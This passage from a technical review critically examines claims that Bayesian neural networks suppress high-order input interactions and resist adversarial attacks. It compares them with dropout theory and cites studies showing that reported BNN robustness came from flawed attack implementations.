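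Telling these apart requires looking at low orders too. The paper claims weaker interactions in BNNs only for high orders, but it measures absolute strength and reports no ratio of high-order to low-order strength. In their 2024 study of training, Ren and colleagues normalised interaction strengths so that growing outputs would not distort the distribution over orders. The same correction would make the BNN comparison much more informative.

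### The parallel with dropout

The best independent support for a link between noise and interaction order comes from work on dropout, a training method that randomly sets some of a network's inputs or hidden values to zero. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2022) proved in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* that input dropout at rate p multiplies an interaction among k variables by (1 − p)^k, apart from a correction that averages out over the data. This is because a product of k variables becomes zero if dropout sets any of them to zero. At a rate of 0.5, half of a single variable's effect remains, but only about 6% of a four-variable product does. *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, an earlier paper from Zhang's lab, also proves that dropout weakens interactions between inputs.

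Unlike the BNN paper, Lengerich and colleagues define an interaction as variation that a group of variables can explain but no smaller group can. Their result is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the Harsanyi dividend or its alternating sum.

The mechanism isn't quite the same, however. Their dropout lowers the average size of an interaction, while the Gaussian noise in Theorem 2.2 leaves the average unchanged and raises the variance. A common version of dropout divides the surviving values by 1 − p, where p is the dropout rate. For a simple product, this version also leaves the average unchanged, and the variance follows Theorem 2.2 with (σ/τ)² replaced by p/(1 − p). The noise in the BNN paper's input experiment, with σ/τ = 0.1, corresponds to a dropout rate of only about 1%. At a rate of 12.5%, the bracket in the variance formula is 2.8 at order 10, about 27 times the BNN paper's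 0.105. A clear effect of dropout on complex interactions therefore doesn't imply a clear effect of much milder noise.

Lengerich and colleagues also tested networks on pure noise, with 25 random inputs and a random target, so that every interaction a network learned was spurious. In networks with 32 units per hidden layer, dropout reduced high-order interactions more than low-order ones, whether they applied it to the inputs or to the hidden units. With 128 units per layer, input dropout worked just as well, but dropout on the hidden units had only a small effect. In theory, dropout on hidden units penalises interactions among those units, not among inputs. This difference matters for BNNs because their weight noise acts throughout the network.

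Their weight-decay experiment is relevant to the KL penalty because weight decay penalises the squares of the weights, as the KL penalty does for the means of a BNN's weights. Weight decay reduced high-order interactions only modestly, and above a strength of 0.2 the networks learned constant functions. Penalising the means alone is therefore unlikely to cause a strong, selective loss of complex interactions, although it could easily weaken all interactions.

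In another test, Lengerich and colleagues trained networks to predict the product of k random binary variables, with enough data to learn every order confidently. Dropout barely affected the network for a single variable but made the network for a four-variable product highly uncertain. So noise can make predictions that depend on a complex interaction much less certain, even with plenty of data to learn it from.

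If noise suppresses complex interactions, the best amount of noise should depend on whether the task contains them. To test this, Lengerich and colleagues added k random features to 20-Newsgroups, a document classification dataset, along with an extra class that was correct only when all k features exceeded 0.5. They report that the best dropout rate fell from 0.375 to 0.25 to 0.125 as k rose from one to three. The trend fits the theory, but the differences in accuracy are tiny. For k = 3, average accuracy over five runs was 0.41 at rates of both 0.125 and 0.25, and 0.39 with no dropout. The result was clearer on data about demand for New York's shared bikes, where the best dropout rate was zero. That demand depends on real interactions of two and three variables, such as those between daily and weekly cycles.

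## Whether avoiding complex concepts makes a network more robust

In the BNN paper, Ren and colleagues suggest that avoiding complex interactions might be an advantage. Their reasons come mostly from Zhang's lab, which has argued for several years that high-order interactions are hard to learn, generalize poorly to new data, and are easily disrupted by adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that make a network misclassify it. Ren and colleagues add that uncertainty in a network's weights weakens these interactions, and they infer in an appendix that BNNs "may exhibit good adversarial robustness".

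### Complex interactions on new data

For their generalization test, the researchers trained standard eight-layer networks on the census and TV news tables. For each class and each set of variables, they averaged the interaction effect separately over the training examples and the test examples. They compared the two lists of averages at each order. The score is the sum of the smaller values in each pair divided by the sum of the larger ones, with positive and negative effects counted separately, so identical lists score 1.

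| Order | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| TV news | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

Part of this steep decline may come from averaging over too few examples, because most high-order effects are near zero and the alternating sum can amplify their noise. If every true average were zero and the two lists held only independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, the score would be about 0.17, and the TV news score at order 9 is no higher. Comparing two random halves of the training data would show how much of the decline comes from this noise.

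In a better-designed study from August 2026, Zhang and colleagues split the Tiny-ImageNet training images in half and trained a separate VGG-16 image classifier on each half. They called an interaction generalizable if it was salient in both networks with the same sign. Generalizable interactions accounted for more than 70% of the total effect at order 1, but only 32.75% at order 6. Overall, the share was 42.7% for positive effects and 31.6% for negative ones.

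Low-order sets are more likely to match by chance, because ten variables form only 10 sets of order 1 but 210 of order 6. If each network picked half of the single variables at random, with random signs, a quarter of its picks would match the other network's. If each picked ten sets of order 6 in the same way, about 2% would match. The order-6 figure is far higher, so a good part of what the networks learned at order 6 carries over to new data. Some mismatches may also come from different random seeds, which could be measured by training two networks on the same half of the data.

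Evidence from deliberately overfitted networks is consistent with the lab's account. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* examined image classifiers trained with between 0 and 30% of the labels wrong. High-order interactions grew stronger as the share of wrong labels rose, even after the researchers adjusted for the size of the outputs. This makes sense, because a network that memorises a mislabelled picture has to tell it apart from similar pictures with correct labels, which probably takes many variables at once. The experiment shows that memorising produces complex interactions, but not that removing them improves predictions, and the bike-demand data showed that some tasks need them.

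The same paper has a small experiment on learning difficulty. Given ten variables, a five-layer network had to output 1 when all the variables in a chosen set were visible and 0 otherwise. It learned small sets directly. With large sets, it first learned a mixture of lower-order interactions and later removed them. The researchers take this as a reason why complex interactions generalize poorly, but the training data contained all 1,024 possible inputs, so there were no new inputs to generalize to. The correct output is also 1 for half of the inputs when the set has one variable, but for only one input when it has all ten. In the ten-variable case, a network that always answers 0 is right on all but one input, which could explain the slow start even if complexity played no role.

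### Two meanings of order

The claim about attacks rests mainly on work by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*. They attacked six kinds of ImageNet classifier with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the network's error while keeping the total change to each pixel within a limit. The attacks changed high-order interactions far more than low-order ones. "Order" has a different meaning in this work, however. Jie Ren and colleagues measure how two variables, i and j, interact while m other variables are visible, and they call m the order:

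average over all sets S of m other variables of [v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)].

The BNN paper's appendix calls this 2021 measure "a bit different" but argues that the results still apply because the measure is built from Harsanyi dividends. The measure is built from them, but each of its orders mixes many Harsanyi orders. A Harsanyi interaction between i, j and k other variables contributes whenever all k are among the m visible ones. With many variables, this happens in about (m/n)^k of cases. A plain pair (k = 0) therefore contributes fully at every order, including the highest.

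Suppose an attack destroys only fifth-order Harsanyi interactions, so k = 3. The 2021 measure then registers about 12% of the change when half of the variables are visible and 86% when 95% are. The published results are similar. In a ResNet-18, interactions fell only a little when fewer than half of the variables were visible, but at 95% the average dropped from 0.01 to −0.059. In an image with hundreds of regions, five is a low order by the BNN paper's definition. The 2021 results show that attacks exploit effects that depend on context, but those effects may involve only a few variables.

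The BNN paper's conclusion also says that the 2021 work by Jie Ren and colleagues "proved" the vulnerability of high-order concepts, but they write that they "discover and partially prove" it. Their proposition equates the pairwise measure with a quantity from information theory when v is the uncertainty about the class. They then argue informally that larger contexts contain more perturbed pixels and so are affected more.

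They also tried to repair attacked images by removing random pixels, which they expected to break up high-order interactions. Removing 30% of the pixels restored the correct answer for 44% of the images that had fooled a standard ResNet-18. But each attack had stopped as soon as it succeeded, so these images were probably just across the decision boundary. Many kinds of disturbance might have moved them back.

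Some direct evidence comes from *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, which measures interactions with the Harsanyi dividend. The lab attacked image and tabular-data classifiers and found that the share of salient interactions that changed sign rose with order. This supports the view that complex interactions are less stable under attack, but counting sign changes ignores how much each effect changed. Ten small effects that change sign can matter less to the output than one large effect that halves. Since the effects add up exactly to the output, the researchers could have reported how much of the total change came from each order.

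### Networks trained to favour one order

A stronger test is to change the interactions and see whether robustness changes too. Deng, Ren and colleagues did this in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (December 2025), using the pairwise measure from 2021. They first report that many kinds of networks have strong low-order and high-order interactions but weak middle-order ones. They attribute this pattern to the number of possible contexts, which is largest for middle orders and makes the learning signal inconsistent.

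The averaging in the measure could produce the same pattern on its own. With 12 variables, each pair has one context of size 0, one of size 10 and 252 of size 5. If the network's outputs were random, averaging over 252 contexts would make the middle-order interactions about 16 times weaker than those at either end. The pattern alone is therefore weak evidence about how networks learn. With the Harsanyi measure, the lab had found the most salient interactions at middle orders, which shows that the two scales have little in common.

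The training experiments are more informative. Deng and colleagues added terms to the training objective that encouraged or penalised chosen ranges of orders, then attacked the resulting networks with PGD. The table gives percentage accuracy under attack for networks with five and eight layers. "Commercial" is a dataset for detecting advertisements.

| Network | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | Commercial, 5 layers | Commercial, 8 layers |
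|---|---|---|---|---|
| High orders penalised | 42.40 | 44.65 | 29.76 | 28.86 |
| Normal | 38.22 | 39.33 | 27.01 | 25.92 |
| Middle orders encouraged | 15.93 | 18.10 | 23.70 | 22.55 |
| Low orders penalised | 7.31 | 2.02 | 22.00 | 20.58 |

This is the lab's best evidence that order affects robustness. Forcing a network to do without low-order interactions made it far less robust on the census data, but penalising high-order ones improved robustness by only three to five percentage points over normal training. The second comparison is the relevant one for BNNs. Even the most robust networks did worse under attack than random guessing, which would be right half the time on these two-class tasks.

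The networks trained with high orders penalised also had smaller gaps between training and test loss, which Deng and colleagues call stronger generalization. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the gap was 0.384, against 0.580 with normal training and 0.761 with low orders penalised. But the network with high orders penalised also fitted its training data less well, with a loss of 0.093 against 0.004 for the other two. On the tabular data, Deng and colleagues compare test accuracies, which were similar for all the variants.

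High-order networks did better at what Deng and colleagues call structural modelling. The researchers masked either random parts of an image or only its edges, which leaves the central object intact. High-order networks had the largest advantage when the object stayed intact, which suggests they relied more on its overall shape. The training method may exaggerate this result. To penalise low orders, the researchers trained the network to be unsure about images with a random half masked, so it would do badly on randomly masked images in the test. If the finding is correct, a network that avoids complex interactions is less able to use global structure.

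### Random noise and deliberate attacks

The BNN paper's theorems are about random noise, but an attacker chooses the direction of the change. For example, a classifier could compute the log-odds of the correct class by adding up the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. It would have no interactions above order 1. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every pixel would typically shift the output by 0.05 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.14, because most of the changes cancel. An attacker who moved every pixel by 0.1 in the harmful direction would shift it by 0.05 × 0.1 × 784 = 3.92, enough to cut the probability of the correct class from 95% to below 30%.

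A network can therefore be simple by the lab's measure, barely react to noise, and still be easy to attack. Jie Ren and colleagues mention a well-known explanation of this type, that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. Their own results also show that attacks can work through low-order effects. Attacks on networks made more robust by adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked examples, worked more through low- and middle-order effects.

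Complex interactions can still be more sensitive to input changes than simple ones. For the simple products in Theorem 2.2, moving every variable a tenth of the way towards its masked value leaves 90% of an order-1 effect but only 35% of an order-10 effect. Weakening complex interactions could make a network more robust if it relies on them heavily, but would do little if its output comes mostly from many small, simple effects.

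### Attacks on BNNs

Ren and colleagues tested BNNs directly by attacking two eight-layer BNNs and the standard networks built from the BNNs' mean weights. Each attack used 20 steps of PGD and could change each input value by at most 0.1. Accuracy on the attacked test examples was as follows:

| | Census | TV news |
|---|---|---|
| BNN | 77.51% | 53.54% |
| Its mean-weight network | 75.22% | 50.54% |

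The BNN did better both times, by 2.3 and 3.0 percentage points. These are small differences from one pair of networks per dataset, with no repeated runs reported. The table doesn't include accuracy without an attack, so the BNNs may have been more accurate to begin with. The census figures are also hard to interpret because about 76% of the people in that dataset belong to the lower income class. A classifier that always predicted that class would score about as well under any attack.

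The test does not link the gap to interaction order. The two networks also differ in confidence and in how much averaging smooths their outputs, and either difference could affect an attack. Someone choosing between a BNN and a standard network would also want a comparison with a standard network trained independently.

The appendix gives the attack's step size and number of steps, but not whether each step used the BNN's averaged prediction or a single draw of weights. With a single draw, the attack is optimised against one network and then tested on the average of several others. That makes the attack weaker and the BNN look more robust than it is.

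Mistakes of this kind have misled researchers before. In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues examined the code behind several claims that BNNs resist attacks. One team had computed its attack on a single randomly chosen network. All the implementations applied the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, twice. With ten classes, the second application turns a prediction of 100% into one of 23%, which distorts the error that the attack is meant to increase. In another case, very large scores made many gradients round to zero, which left the attack with no direction to follow. After Feng and colleagues fixed the errors in that code, the accuracy of a mean-field BNN under PGD on MNIST fell from a reported 93.8% to 0.07%.

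They then trained their own networks, including mean-field BNNs of the type used in the Ren paper. Their attacks sampled the weights ten times at every step and targeted the averaged prediction. The one-step attack in the table is weaker and moves each pixel only once. All figures are percentage accuracies for small convolutional networks.

| | MNIST, no attack | One step | PGD | FashionMNIST, no attack | One step | PGD |
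|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field BNN | 99.21 | 2.60 | 0.64 | 92.58 | 13.95 | 5.50 |
| Standard network | 99.34 | 37.18 | 1.10 | 92.27 | 34.73 | 8.02 |

PGD broke both kinds of network almost completely, and the BNN did slightly worse. Feng and colleagues found no significant difference in robustness overall, including with smaller perturbations. BNNs trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a much more exact and computationally intensive method, reached only 0.57% robust accuracy on MNIST and 6.73% on FashionMNIST, so the mean-field approximation isn't the main reason BNNs lack robustness.

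A BNN might still be useful if it were unsure about attacked inputs and could refuse to classify them. Feng and colleagues tested this with an equal mix of clean and attacked images, rejecting the most uncertain ones first. They averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. Perfect detection would give 87.5% and random rejection about 50%. The mean-field BNN scored 35% on MNIST under PGD, and 20% when the attack also aimed to lower its uncertainty. It was typically more certain about attacked images than about clean ones.

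Feng and colleagues' results are strong evidence against inferring that BNNs are robust from the Ren paper's finding that they have weaker complex interactions. The results don't contradict the finding itself, because Feng and colleagues did not examine the Ren paper or measure interactions. The small advantage that the Ren paper reports for BNNs on tabular data could be real, but confirming it would require an attack on the averaged prediction.

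### A guarantee with infinite data

The Ren paper also cites a theoretical result as proof that BNNs resist attacks. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) proves that under ideal conditions the average gradient of a BNN's error with respect to its input is zero at almost every data point, so a gradient-based attack that starts there has no direction to follow.

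The proof assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface in the space of possible inputs, just as photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all pixel patterns. With unlimited data and a large enough network, the error is zero everywhere on this surface, so the gradient along it is zero too. Away from the surface, the data don't constrain the network. For every network whose error rises in one direction off the surface, another fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient. If the prior is uninformative, both networks are equally probable, and their gradients cancel when averaged.

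This cancellation requires the exact distribution over weights that the data imply, which a mean-field BNN only approximates. Carbone and colleagues expected good protection even with finite data and approximations that need less computation, but their supporting experiments are among those that Feng and colleagues overturned. Feng and colleagues accept the theorem.

Even in the ideal case, the theorem applies only at the data points. A network's average output can be flat at an image but change sharply a short distance away, so an attack that begins with a random step could still reach a point with a usable gradient. The proof doesn't involve interaction order, so it gives no reason to expect that weaker complex interactions would make a BNN safer.
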